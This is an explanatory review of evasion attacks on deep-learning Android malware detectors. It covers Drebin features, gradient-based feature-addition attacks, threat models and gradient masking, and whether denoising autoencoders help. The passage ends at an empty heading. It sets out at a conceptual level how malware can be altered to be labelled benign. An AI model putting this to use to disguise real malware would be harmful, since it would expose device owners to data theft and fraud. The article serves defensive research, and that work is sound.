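# Evasion Attacks on Deep Malware Classifiers and the Role of Denoising Autoencoders

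## How deep malware classifiers work and what an evasion attack is

Malware is software that harms the people whose devices it runs on, for example by stealing their data or sending text messages at their expense. A malware detector examines a program and labels it malicious or benign. Older detectors search each file for signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts have extracted from known malware. Park and Yener (2020) note in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* that somebody has to catch and analyse a sample before a signature for it can exist, so new or disguised malware tends to get through. With machine learning, developers instead train a statistical model on many programs whose labels they know, and the model then estimates the labels of programs nobody has analysed. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam,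 2021) lists Windows Defender and Avast among the products that rely on machine learning.

Many of the models that researchers study are deep neural networks, which pass their input through several layers of simple arithmetic units. These networks have a weakness that first became known in image recognition. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) showed in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* that an attacker can change a malicious app's label from "malicious" to "benign" by altering a few of the properties a network takes as input. This is called an evasion attack. Attackers have used autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and rebuild it, to choose these changes, and defenders have used them to undo the changes.

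### From a program to a list of numbers

A classifier works on features, measurable properties of a program. Static features come from examining the file without running it. They include the permissions an app requests, the strings and byte sequences in its code, and its API calls (requests to the operating system). Dynamic features come from running the program in a sandbox, an isolated test machine that records which files the program changes, which processes it starts and what it sends over the network.

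Dynamic analysis, which monitors a program while it runs, needs too much computing power for a phone, according to Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) in *DREBIN*. Their static method took about ten seconds per app on the phones of the time. But static analysis can miss code that an app disguises or loads only once it is running. Most research on evasion uses static features, partly for convenience. Grosse and colleagues chose them because dynamic features are much harder to manipulate.

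Drebin is both a detection method by Arp and colleagues and the dataset they released with it. An Android app package contains compiled code and a manifest, a file that lists the app's parts and the access it requests. Drebin takes four groups of features from the manifest and four from the code. The counts below come from Grosse and colleagues.

| Feature group | Source | Example | Number of features |
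|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | Manifest | Access to the camera or GPS | 4,513 |
| Requested permissions | Manifest | Permission to send text messages | 3,812 |
| App components | Manifest | Name of a background service | 218,951 |
| Filtered intents | Manifest | Notice that the phone has restarted | 6,379 |
| Restricted API calls | Code | A call that requires a permission | 733 |
| Used permissions | Code | A permission that the app's calls in fact need | 70 |
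| Suspicious API calls | Code | Reading the phone's identifier | 315 |
| Network addresses | Code | A web address in the code | 310,447 |

Drebin represents an app as a feature vector with one entry for each of about 545,000 features. An entry is 1 if the app has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. An app that sends text messages to premium numbers has a 1 for the permission to send messages, a 1 for the telephone hardware, and a 0 for almost everything else. The average app in the dataset has 48 features and the average malicious app has 62, so more than 99.9% of a typical vector is zeros. Component names and network addresses make up 97% of the features, and many of them occur in only one app.

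Researchers therefore shorten the list before training. Li, Li and colleagues kept the 10,000 most frequent features in *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020). *DRMD* (2025), a study of detecting malware as it changes, calls a selection of 10,000 Drebin features the standard representation in Android malware detection, while *ADAPT* (2025) uses 16,978 on apps from 2019 to 2021.

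The feature definitions have lasted better than the data. Arp and colleagues gathered their 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps between August 2010 and October 2012. They counted an app as malicious if at least two of ten antivirus scanners flagged it, and such labels shift as the scanners change. Years later, Li and colleagues sent 54,829 of the "benign" apps back to a scanning service and dropped from their experiments the 12,496 that at least one scanner flagged.

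Detectors also miss more malware as they age. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) applied the Drebin definitions to more than a million apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained a small neural network on the apps from 2013 and 2014. The network missed 2.5% of the malware from those two years, 52% from 2016 and 2017, and 64% from 2018 to 2025, although nobody had tailored that malware to it. Results on the original Drebin apps can therefore be used to compare defences under fixed conditions, but they are a poor estimate of how well those defences would protect a phone today.

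### From the numbers to a label

Drebin's own classifier assigns each feature a weight, adds up the weights of an app's features, and flags the app as malware if the sum passes a threshold. In 2014 it caught 94% of the malware while flagging 1% of the benign apps. A deep network adds layers between the features and the label. In a fully connected network, every unit in a layer receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The unit multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The last layer produces one score for "benign" and one for "malicious", and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one. The app gets the label with the higher probability.

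A toy network with four features and two hidden units illustrates the arithmetic. Features *a* and *b* are common in malware, and *c* and *d* are common in benign apps. The first unit computes 2*a* + *b* − *c* − *d*, or zero if that is negative, and its output is the malicious score. The second computes *c* + *d*, which is the benign score. A malicious app with the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) gets scores of 3 and 0, which softmax turns into a 95% probability of malware.

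The networks in this research are larger but still small by the standards of deep learning. Grosse and colleagues got their best balance of errors, and about 98% accuracy, with two hidden layers of 200 units each. Li and colleagues used two layers of 160 units. A network with 10,000 input features and two 200-unit layers has about two million weights. To set these weights, a training algorithm computes the gradient, which is how much the network's error would change if each weight moved slightly. It then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times over the training data.

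The same calculation can also estimate how much changing a given input feature would lower the malicious score. Many attacks start from this estimate.

### Evasion attacks

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on such models by when they happen. A poisoning attack tampers with training, while an evasion attack modifies the samples the model receives after training, without changing the model itself. A modified sample of this kind is called an adversarial example.

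Li and colleagues give a formal definition. Let *f* be the classifier, **x** the feature vector of a malicious program and *y* its true label. Let *M* be the manipulation set, the feature changes that the attacker can make without breaking the malware, and let *S*(**x**, *M*) be all the vectors that those changes can produce from **x**. The attacker looks for a vector **x′** such that

*f*(**x′**) ≠ *y*, where **x′** ∈ *S*(**x**, *M*).

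With only two labels, the attacker needs a vector they can produce that the classifier labels benign. In the toy network, suppose the attacker can add *c* and *d* but must keep the harmful features *a* and *b*. Adding *c* gives (1, 1, 1, 0), with malware and benign scores of 2 and 1 and a 73% probability of malware. Adding *d* too gives (1, 1, 1, 1), with scores of 1 and 2 and a 27% probability of malware. The label is now "benign", although *a* and *b* are still present. Studies usually also limit the number of changes; Grosse and colleagues allowed 20. They ignored the reverse attack, which would make a harmless app look malicious, reasoning that an honest developer would not want it.

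The definition also applies to images, but two conditions make malware different. The first is that its features are discrete. An attacker can brighten a pixel by an amount too small to see, whereas an app either requests a permission or does not. A gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change, so it may be wrong about a change from 0 to 1, which is the only one available. Trying every combination is also infeasible, because there are more than 10<sup>61</sup> ways to add 20 features to an app that already has 48 of 10,000.

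The altered program must also still do its harm. A picture remains valid after any small change to a pixel, but changing one byte of a program can leave it with a bad instruction, as Park and Yener explain. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the vectors, from the problem space, which contains the programs. Converting a program to its vector is routine, but there is no general way to convert a vector back to a program, since different programs can share a vector and some vectors may belong to no working program.

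They set four requirements for a real attack. The changes must be ones a machine can make, and they must preserve the program's behaviour. The modified program should look plausible to a human analyst, and the changes should survive routine clean-up before classification, such as the removal of unused code. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so meeting the second requirement means passing a set of tests.

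Features also depend on one another. Pierazzi and colleagues use the term "side-effect features" for those that change as a by-product of an intended change. In Drebin, the used permissions follow from the requested permissions and the restricted API calls, so Li and colleagues don't let their simulated attacker add or remove used permissions directly. An attack that sets each feature value separately can produce a vector that no app has.

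Most studies deal with the second condition by letting the attacker only add features, so zeros in the vector may become ones but ones may not become zeros. Removing something may disable the program's malicious behaviour, while adding a declaration to the manifest usually leaves its behaviour unchanged. Grosse and colleagues were stricter and allowed additions only to the manifest. Allowing only additions is a reasonable safeguard, but it makes the attacker weaker than a real one, who can also hide features. Li and colleagues allowed some removals for this reason. Pierazzi and colleagues object that some additions are too easy to spot, because a filter can detect and discard permissions that an app requests but never uses. A defence that withstands additions has therefore been tested against only some of the changes a real attacker can make. Many studies also change only the vector, without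 building a program and checking that it runs.

### What the attacker knows

The same defence can look strong or weak depending on how much the attacker knows, so every study has to state a threat model. A white-box attacker knows everything about the detector, including its weights and defences. A black-box attacker knows nothing except, in most definitions, the detector's outputs for programs the attacker submits. A grey-box attacker has some level of knowledge between these two, and Park and Yener warn that the term means little until a study specifies what the attacker knows.

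Two of the main studies of denoising autoencoders define a grey-box attacker differently, so their grey-box results cannot be compared. In the study by Li and colleagues, the grey-box attacker knows the training data and the feature list but not how the defender's model learns. *MalPurifier* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested a classifier with an autoencoder in front of it that cleans each input. Its grey-box attacker knows the classifier but is unaware of the autoencoder, and its black-box attacker disguises the code without querying the detector.

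An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. If a classifier has a cleaning stage, an attacker who doesn't know about that stage looks for changes that fool the classifier alone, and the cleaning may remove them. An adaptive attacker looks for changes that still fool the classifier after cleaning. Zhou and colleagues use "adaptive" and "white-box" for the same setting, but the two ideas differ because white-box means full access to the defence, which does not guarantee that the attack makes good use of it.

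Attackers without access to the detector can train a surrogate model as a stand-in for it. They either train the surrogate on similar data or send programs to the real detector and use its outputs as labels. They then work out their changes on the surrogate and try them on the real detector. This often succeeds because models that learn the same task tend to make similar mistakes, an effect called transfer. Li and colleagues measured it in 2020 on 800 malicious Drebin apps. Their undefended network flagged 96.6% of the apps before any attack. When they ran the method of Grosse and colleagues on a surrogate with a different layer size, the network flagged 1.1% of the altered vectors, compared with 0% when they ran it on the network directly, so keeping the network secret would have given it almost no protection. White-box tests, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, are still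 more demanding, because the best change such an attacker could find does at least as much damage as any change found on a surrogate within the same limits.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses an input, such as a feature vector, into a much shorter list of numbers called the code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the code. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. Because the code is too short to hold every detail, the network learns regularities in its training data, for instance that certain permissions and API calls occur together. It rebuilds inputs that resemble its training data well and unusual ones badly, so a defender can treat a bad reconstruction as a warning sign.

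A denoising autoencoder (DAE) is trained to reconstruct a vector from a damaged copy, which is harder than reconstructing it from an intact one. The damage may be random, with some entries set to 0 or 1, or it may come from a simulated attack; Li and colleagues used both. To repair the vector, the network has to learn which entries do not fit with the rest. Researchers hope it will treat an attacker's changes as another kind of damage. Zhou and colleagues pass each vector through a DAE before classification, a method called purification. Li and colleagues train a DAE together with the classifier to make the classifier less sensitive to the changes.

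In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder produces a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. Training keeps these distributions close to a simple standard distribution, so that a code drawn at random from the standard one decodes into something resembling the training data. A VAE can therefore generate new examples as well as rebuild existing ones. Zhou and colleagues preferred a DAE for cleaning malware vectors because it lacks this training constraint and so scales more easily.

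### Counting the errors

A detector's false positive rate is the share of benign programs it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of malware it misses. Overall accuracy combines both kinds of error and can mislead when malware is rare. If 1% of programs are malicious, a detector that flags nothing is 99% accurate.

Small differences in the false positive rate matter for the same reason. On unattacked Drebin apps, Zhou and colleagues measured a rate of 0.51% for a plain network and 2.55% for the same network behind their denoising autoencoder. If an app store screens 100,000 apps and 1% are malware, the plain network raises about 505 false alarms among the 99,000 benign apps, and the defended network raises about 2,525. The defended network misses slightly less malware (7.05% against 8.07%), so it catches about ten more malicious apps. About 65% of the plain network's alarms are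 correct, compared with 27% of the defended network's.

How much this matters depends on where the detector runs. Arp and colleagues considered a false positive rate of 1% acceptable on a phone, because the average American smartphone in 2012 had 41 apps, and at that rate most owners would never see a false alarm. At the same rate, the store would have to check 990 benign apps by hand. Test sets with equal numbers of benign and malicious apps, such as one of the two in *MalPurifier*, make the problem hard to see.

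Researchers usually measure performance under attack by attacking only the malware in the test set and reporting the share that the detector still flags, so the figure leaves out false alarms. Many papers call this share accuracy, although "detection rate under attack" describes it better. A detector that flagged every program would score 100%, so the rate has to be read together with the false positive rate. Grosse and colleagues instead report a misclassification rate, which counts only malware that the network had caught before the attack. Subtracting it from 100% does not give the detection rate, because it excludes malware that the network missed from the start.

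## What theory says about small feature changes and about denoising

A detector small enough to work out by hand shows how a few feature changes defeat a classifier, and when a denoising autoencoder (DAE) can repair the damage. It has six features. Features *a*, *b* and *c* are more common in malware, and *d*, *e* and *f* are more common in benign apps. The detector computes

score = 2*a* + 1.5*b* + *c* − *d* − 1.2*e* − 0.8*f* − 1.5

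and labels an app malicious if the score is zero or higher. The logistic function, which is softmax for two labels, turns the score into a probability of malware, *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−score)). A malicious app with the vector (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) scores 2.0, so *p* is 0.88. Suppose an attacker can add *d*, *e* and *f* but cannot remove *a* or *b*. Adding *e* lowers the score to 0.8. Adding *d* as well lowers it to −0.2 and *p* to 0.45, and the app evades detection.

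### How far a small change can move the loss

Training measures a network's error with a loss function *L*. For a malicious app the usual loss is −ln *p*, which is near zero when the network is confident and right. It is 0.127 for the original toy app, and the label flips to benign once it passes 0.693, where *p* drops below one half. The gradient ∇*L* lists how fast the loss rises as each feature rises. For a small change **δ** to the vector **x**,

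*L*(**x** + **δ**) − *L*(**x**) ≈ ∇*L*(**x**) · **δ**,

which is each feature's slope times the change in that feature, added up. An attacker with a budget of *η* looks for the change of size at most *η* that makes this sum largest. The largest sum available for a budget of 1 is known as the dual norm of the gradient, written ‖∇*L*‖<sub>*</sub>, so the most the attacker can achieve is

largest rise in loss ≈ *η* ‖∇*L*(**x**)‖<sub>*</sub>.

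*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the formula for image classifiers. The dual norm depends on how one measures the size of a change. If size means the number of flipped features, the dual norm is the steepest single slope, because the attacker gains most by changing the input where the loss climbs fastest. If size means the largest change to any one input, as is common for pixels, the attacker can change every input at once, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of all the slopes.

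In the toy detector, each slope is the feature's weight times −(1 − *p*), a factor of −0.119 for the original app. The steepest slope is 0.238, for *a*, so the formula gives a maximum rise of about 0.48 for two changes. Adding *d* and *e* actually raises the loss by 0.67, from 0.127 to 0.798. The formula underestimates the rise because the slopes grow as features are added, with 1 − *p* going from 0.12 to 0.55 once both are in. A first-order bound is exact only for vanishingly small changes, and a flip from 0 to 1 is not small. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms can dominate, although the first-order term accounted for most of the effect on their images.

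For larger changes, Li and colleagues add up the slopes along the whole path from the original vector to the altered one. This gives a true upper limit, with the steepest gradient anywhere within reach in place of the gradient at the start:

|*L*(**x** + **δ**) − *L*(**x**)| ≤ *η* × (largest ‖∇*L*‖<sub>*</sub> within distance *η* of **x**).

With two additions to the toy app, the steepest slope within reach is 0.55 × 2 = 1.1, so the limit is 2.2, more than three times the actual rise. For a deep network, finding the steepest slope within reach is a hard problem. The inequality explains why flatter slopes should help, but it alone does not prove that a given network is safe.

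The theory suggests a way to train a more robust classifier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, to first order, training on small attacks has the same effect as adding a penalty on the dual norm of the gradient. Li and colleagues use a version of this, called adversarial regularization, for defenders who don't know the attacker's manipulation set. They shift the training vectors slightly in the direction that raises the loss, without checking whether a working program could produce the result.

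### Why white-box loss limits grey-box loss

A change that a grey-box attacker finds on a surrogate cannot raise the real detector's loss more than the best change open to a white-box attacker with the same budget and manipulation set. Li and colleagues derive this from the gradient inequalities, but it follows more simply because the white-box attacker can choose from the same changes and takes the one that raises that loss most.

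With two labels, the argument applies to detection as well as loss. If any permitted change makes the detector label the malware benign, then the change with the highest loss does so too. A defender who could withstand the best white-box attack would therefore also withstand attacks that use surrogates. Li, Li and colleagues (2018) state the result for the "optimal white-box attack" and for a budget of any size in *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples*, the first version of this work.

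Testers run a particular search method for a limited number of steps, so they may miss the optimal change. In Li and colleagues' 2020 measurements, one attack worked worse with full access to the network than with a surrogate. They attacked their adversarially regularized network with BGA, which at each step adds every absent feature whose slope passes a threshold. The network flagged 91.5% of the malware when they computed the slopes on the network itself, but only 71.1% when they computed them on a surrogate. A related method, BCA, adds only the steepest feature at each step, and with full access it cut the detection rate to 16.6%. The 91.5% therefore reflected a weakness of BGA, which missed evasive vectors that were within reach.

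### Gradient masking

Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines this as a mismatch between the directions of the local slope and the nearest adversarial examples. The adversarial examples still exist, but following the slope no longer leads to them.

Multiplying the toy detector's score by 20 is enough to mask its gradient. Every app keeps its label, because the sign of the score doesn't change, and the same two additions still evade detection. But the original malware now scores 40, so 1 − *p* is about 4 × 10<sup>−18</sup>. A computer working at standard precision rounds *p* to 1 and computes a slope of exactly zero for every feature. An attack that follows the gradient therefore makes no changes, and a tester who ran only that attack would report a detection rate of 100%. An attacker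 using a surrogate with scores of ordinary size would find *e* and *d* immediately.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) found in experiments that a model hardened against small changes still misclassified up to 71% of the examples attackers crafted on a surrogate model, whereas hardening against larger changes stopped the attack. The paper therefore counts robustness to small changes alone as a form of gradient masking. Adversarial regularization, which also trains on small changes, is open to the same objection.

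Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading conference that year and found that seven depended on masked gradients. Some of the defences used operations that have no slope, some added randomness, and others chained so many computations that the slope vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that should make a tester suspicious:

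- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with it, as happened to Li and colleagues.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the attacker's success rate.
- An attacker with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.

The last sign needs adjusting before it applies to malware. An attacker who can change every pixel can turn one picture into another, so an unlimited attack on an image classifier should always succeed. If attackers can only add features, however, they can't remove feature *a* from an app, so a detector that flagged every app with *a* would withstand any number of additions, even without gradient masking.

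Autoencoders have come under the same suspicion, since placing one in front of a classifier might only make the gradients harder to use. But an ordinary DAE is a smooth function, so a white-box attacker can compute gradients through the DAE and the classifier together. According to Athalye and colleagues, this is often enough to defeat a smooth denoising stage. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of test on images in *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, and their results suggest that the protection is real but small. Under a many-step white-box attack on handwritten digits, accuracy was 71% with an autoencoder and 31% without. The autoencoder also helped against attacks built on surrogate models, which is evidence that masking was not the whole explanation. However, it also shrank the gradients on the digits, and Kim and colleagues accept that this may explain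 part of the gain. When they made the permitted change four times as large, white-box accuracy fell to 2.5%. On a harder set of colour photographs, the autoencoder raised accuracy under attack only from 2.6% to 5.1%, even with the smaller permitted change.

### What a denoising autoencoder learns

Let **x** be a clean vector, *N*(**x**) a randomly damaged copy of it, and *r* the whole DAE, encoder and decoder together. Training adjusts *r* to minimise

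average of ‖*r*(*N*(**x**)) − **x**‖²

over the training vectors and the random damage. Li and colleagues add up two such errors, one for random damage and one for simulated attacks.

Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out the best possible *r* when the damage is Gaussian noise **ε**, a random amount added to every entry. Fix one damaged vector **x̃**. Many clean vectors could have produced it, and the single guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average, each weighted by how probable it is. If *q* is the density of clean data, meaning how common vectors are around each point, the best reconstruction is

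*r*\*(**x̃**) = E[*q*(**x̃** − **ε**)(**x̃** − **ε**)] / E[*q*(**x̃** − **ε**)],

where E is the average over the noise. Each **x̃** − **ε** is a candidate for the clean original. Candidates count for more if such vectors are common, and if the noise needed to get from them to **x̃** is likely.

When the noise is weak, with a small variance σ², the formula simplifies to

*r*\*(**x**) ≈ **x** + σ² ∇ log *q*(**x**).

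The DAE moves its input slightly toward where clean data are denser. Alain and Bengio also show that training with weak noise penalises the slope of *r*, so the output changes little when the input moves away from the data. Li and colleagues base their case for the DAE on this result, concluding that the representations of a well-trained DAE are insensitive to certain types of small changes.

That is a modest conclusion, and the theorem behind it assumes continuous inputs, whereas Drebin features are zeros and ones. Bengio, Yao and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models*, extended the theory to discrete data and to almost any kind of damage. In their version the DAE estimates the probability of each clean vector given the damaged one, which follows Bayes' rule:

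P(clean | damaged) ∝ P(clean) × P(damaged | clean).

What a denoising autoencoder (DAE) does to an attacked program depends on how common the clean vector is and how likely the training corruption was to turn it into the observed vector. An attacker has no reason to choose changes that the training corruption was likely to produce.

### Denoising the toy app

An ideal denoiser now processes each vector before the toy detector scores it. Its training data contained equal numbers of two clean vectors, the malware (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and a benign app (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and the noise flipped each feature with probability 0.1. After the attacker adds *d* and *e*, the malware's vector is (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0). Noise would produce this vector from the original malware by flipping two features and leaving four unchanged, with probability 0.1² × 0.9⁴. It would produce the same vector from the benign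 app by flipping three and leaving three unchanged, with probability 0.1³ × 0.9³. The first probability is nine times the second, so the odds are 9 to 1 that the original was malware. The denoiser outputs the average of the two clean vectors, weighted by those odds, which scores 1.35, so the detector flags the app again.

If the attacker also adds *f*, the vector becomes (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1). This is three flips from the malware and two from the benign app, so the odds reverse to 9 to 1 in favor of the benign app.

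| Features added | Score | Probability of malware | Odds, malware to benign | Probability after denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 88% | 59,049 to 1 | 88% |
| *e* | 0.8 | 69% | 729 to 1 | 88% |
| *e*, *d* | −0.2 | 45% | 9 to 1 | 79% |
| *e*, *d*, *f* | −1.0 | 27% | 1 to 9 | 2% |

An attacker who doesn't know about the denoiser stops after two additions, and the defence catches the app. An attacker who knows about it makes a third, and the denoiser then helps the attack by removing most of *a* and *b*, which lowers the probability of malware from 27% to 2%.

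The jump between the last two rows is an example of an effect Alain and Bengio describe. The DAE's pull switches from one dense region of data to another at a boundary between them. The output barely responds to the input near a typical clean vector, but near the boundary one added feature changes it from mostly malware to mostly benign. Low sensitivity around the data comes with high sensitivity somewhere between the dense regions, and an attacker can search for that place.

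The odds also depend on how common each kind of app was in the training data. The toy denoiser was trained on equal numbers of benign and malicious apps. In the Drebin data as Li and colleagues cleaned it, benign apps outnumber malicious ones by about 7.5 to 1. At that ratio, the 9 to 1 odds that the two-addition version is malicious would drop to about 1.2 to 1. If 1% of the training apps were malicious, the odds would be 11 to 1 in favour of benign, and the denoiser would not undo the attacker's changes in either version.

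### Why hostile additions differ from random noise

The toy denoiser is very good at removing the kind of damage it was trained on. The two clean vectors differ in five features, and random flips mislead the denoiser only if they change at least three of the five. That happens to fewer than 1% of damaged malware vectors. The attacker's three additions always mislead the denoiser, because the attacker chooses them from those five features.

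The gap between adversarial and random changes widens as the number of features grows. Consider one unit with *n* inputs and weights of typical size 1/√*n*, roughly as in a network before training. An attacker who shifts every input by a small amount *t* in the harmful direction moves the output by about *n* × *t*/√*n* = *t*√*n*. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, so they move the output by only about *t*. With 10,000 inputs, the attacker's shift moves the output about a hundred times as far. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ<sub>p</sub> and Gaussian noise*, proves that for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, random noise must be about √*n* times as large as the distance to the decision boundary before it changes the label. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) relates random and adversarial noise for nonlinear classifiers. Passing a test with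 random noise is therefore very weak evidence that a classifier will withstand attacks.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the √*n* growth holds for most standard networks before training, and in their experiments it persisted after training unless they penalised the gradients heavily. In 2018, Li and colleagues took this growth as a sign that malware classifiers are highly vulnerable because their vectors are very long. The growth supports that inference less than it seems to, because it comes from letting the total change increase with the number of inputs. That is reasonable for an image, where every pixel can shift slightly, but an attacker with a fixed budget of 20 additions can use only 20 slopes, however long the vector is. A longer feature list does give that attacker more slopes to choose from, but the theorem doesn't cover this effect.

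The noise level used in training also limits what a DAE can learn. With weak noise, training includes no inputs far from the clean data, and Alain and Bengio show a trained DAE whose output for such inputs points in useless directions, sometimes toward places with no data. With strong noise, the DAE learns a less detailed picture of the data. Bengio and colleagues also warn that the estimate may be poor for clean vectors far from the damaged one. An attacker who changes many features can therefore produce an input outside the region covered by the DAE's training.

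### Assuming that only malware changes

The toy denoiser treats malware and benign apps as equally likely to have been altered. But attackers disguise malware and have no reason to alter benign apps. Suppose the defender therefore assumes that benign apps always arrive intact. The vector with all three additions differs from the benign one, so under this assumption it cannot have come from a benign app. This replaces the earlier odds of 9 to 1 for benign with certainty that the app is malware, so the attack fails.

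The denoiser causes false alarms on benign apps that are slightly unusual. For example, the detector alone gives (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), a harmless app with feature *a*, an 8% probability of being malware and lets it pass. But in the denoiser's model, this vector can only come from heavily altered malware, so the denoiser reconstructs it as malware and the detector flags it. If each feature of a real benign app has a 10% chance of differing from the typical benign app, only 53% of benign apps match it exactly, and the defence flags the other 47%.

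A narrower assumption causes fewer false alarms. Suppose malware only gains features, so that it always keeps *a* and *b*. Then the defender needs to suspect only apps with both, which make up 1% of the benign apps in this example. Even so, if 1% of all apps are malicious, about half the alarms would be false. This assumption also fails as soon as an attacker learns to hide *a* or *b*. Training a DAE on simulated attacks moves it toward assumptions of this kind, to the extent that the simulation alters malware but not benign apps. How far it should move depends on how varied benign apps are and on what attackers can do, and the DAE can learn neither from clean data.

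### The mimicry limit

No assumption helps when an altered malicious program has exactly the same feature vector as some benign program. Any function of that vector gives the same output for both, whether it is a classifier, a DAE followed by a classifier, or a vote among a hundred such models. The detector therefore either misses the malware or flags the benign program. Adding randomness doesn't separate them either, since both then have the same chance of being flagged.

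Mimicry attacks aim for this point but can be effective without reaching it. Of the white-box attacks that Li and colleagues tried, mimicry was the most effective against their combination of a DAE and adversarial training. Whether an attacker can reach the point depends on the manipulation set. In the toy example, an attacker who can hide *a* and *b* can reproduce the typical benign app exactly, but one who can only add features cannot, because that app has neither *a* nor *b*. However, if each feature of a benign app has a 10% chance of differing from the typical app, 0.66% of benign apps have the vector (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1), which the second attacker can reach by adding three features.

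Distinguishing two programs with identical features requires measuring something else about them. For instance, programs with the same static features may behave differently in a sandbox. Shortening the feature list can only remove differences between programs. If Drebin's roughly 545,000 features are cut to 10,000, some programs that differed on the full list may become identical.

### When a changed vector corresponds to a real program

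So far the attacker has edited vectors. In 2019, Pierazzi and colleagues set out the conditions such an edit must meet to correspond to a program. Let *z* be the original program and φ the procedure that extracts its features, so that **x** = φ(*z*). The attacker applies a sequence *T* of transformations to get a new program *T*(*z*). The sequence is valid if it meets their four requirements: it can be applied automatically, preserves the program's behaviour, produces a plausible program and resists clean-up. Resisting clean-up means that *A*(*T*(*z*)) = *T*(*z*) for every clean-up operation *A* that the defender might run first.

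The attacker wants a valid *T* whose feature vector the classifier labels benign. That vector is

φ(*T*(*z*)) = **x** + **δ** + **u**,

where **δ** is the change the attacker intended and **u** contains the side-effect features. Adding an API call, for example, may require valid parameters and an imported library, and each of these can switch on features of its own. Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can raise or lower the score. In general the attacker can't calculate them in advance, and inserting the same piece of code into two different programs can produce different ones.

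Pierazzi and colleagues prove a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for an evasive program to exist. The necessary condition is that some permitted change to the vector evades the classifier. This is sufficient if, for every permitted **δ**, there is also a valid *T* that produces exactly **x** + **δ**. Images meet this added requirement because anyone can set each pixel separately. Software generally doesn't, although an attacker can restrict the search to features they control exactly.

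The toy app falls between the two theorems if *d* is an API call whose library always switches on *c*. Adding *d* lowers the score by 1, but *c* raises it by 1, so the attacker gains nothing. Adding *e* and *f* lowers the score to exactly 0, which the detector still labels malicious, and the attacker has no other features to add. Some feature vector would evade the detector, but no program has that vector. If *e* switched on *f* as a side effect instead, adding *e* and *d* would lower the score to −1.0, further than the attacker planned. An attacker who expects side effects can aim for a score well below the threshold to leave a margin.

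The first theorem is more useful to a defender. If no permitted vector evades the detector, no program does, provided that the permitted vectors cover everything real transformations can produce, including side effects and hidden features. Experiments on vectors can miss attacks that use changes the experiments exclude, and they can count attacks that no program could carry out, as with the toy app.

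## Experiments in which gradients or generative adversarial networks choose the changes

Between 2016 and 2020, several research groups attacked malware detectors in the laboratory. Most used the gradient of a neural network to choose the changes, while one group trained a second network to choose them. Almost all the experiments produced only altered vectors, so they do not show how easily an attacker could exploit the weaknesses.

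### Adding the steepest feature

Grosse and colleagues adapted their 2016 attack from an attack on images. The attacker has full access to the network. For every feature the app lacks, the attack computes the slope of the benign probability with respect to that feature. It adds the feature with the largest positive slope and then recomputes all the slopes, because each addition changes them. The search ends when the label flips, when the app has 20 new features, or when no remaining feature has a positive slope. On the toy detector, the attack would add *e* first and then *d*.

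The attack adds only manifest features so that the malware keeps working. It adds at most 20, which keeps the total within the normal range, because the average malicious app with 20 additions would still have fewer features than about a quarter of unmodified malicious apps.

Grosse and colleagues attacked 35 networks that differed in size and in the share of malware in each training batch. One network, with two layers of 200 units and 30% malware per batch, had 98.4% accuracy before the attack, a false positive rate of 1.3% and a false negative rate of 9.7%. The attack made this network misclassify as benign 63% of the malware it had caught, reducing its detection rate to 33%. Across all 35 networks, the attack worked on 35% to 84% of the malware each had caught, adding 10 to 18 features on average.

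They also tried to harden the networks with distillation, in which a second network of the same shape trains on the first network's output probabilities instead of the original labels. In the best case, this cut the share of flipped labels from 64% to 38.5%, but the distilled networks missed considerably more malware when not under attack. On images, distillation had cut the share to about 5%.

Retraining adds altered malware, correctly labelled, to the training data. With 100 altered examples, the share of flipped labels for one network fell from 73% to 67%, but with 250 it rose to 79%. The improvement may be due to chance, since the share was 63% in the main experiment for a network with the same layers and the same share of malware. Shortening the feature list usually made the attack more successful. When the network used only manifest features, the ones the attacker can add, the attack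 flipped up to 99% of the labels.

### Searching among zeros and ones

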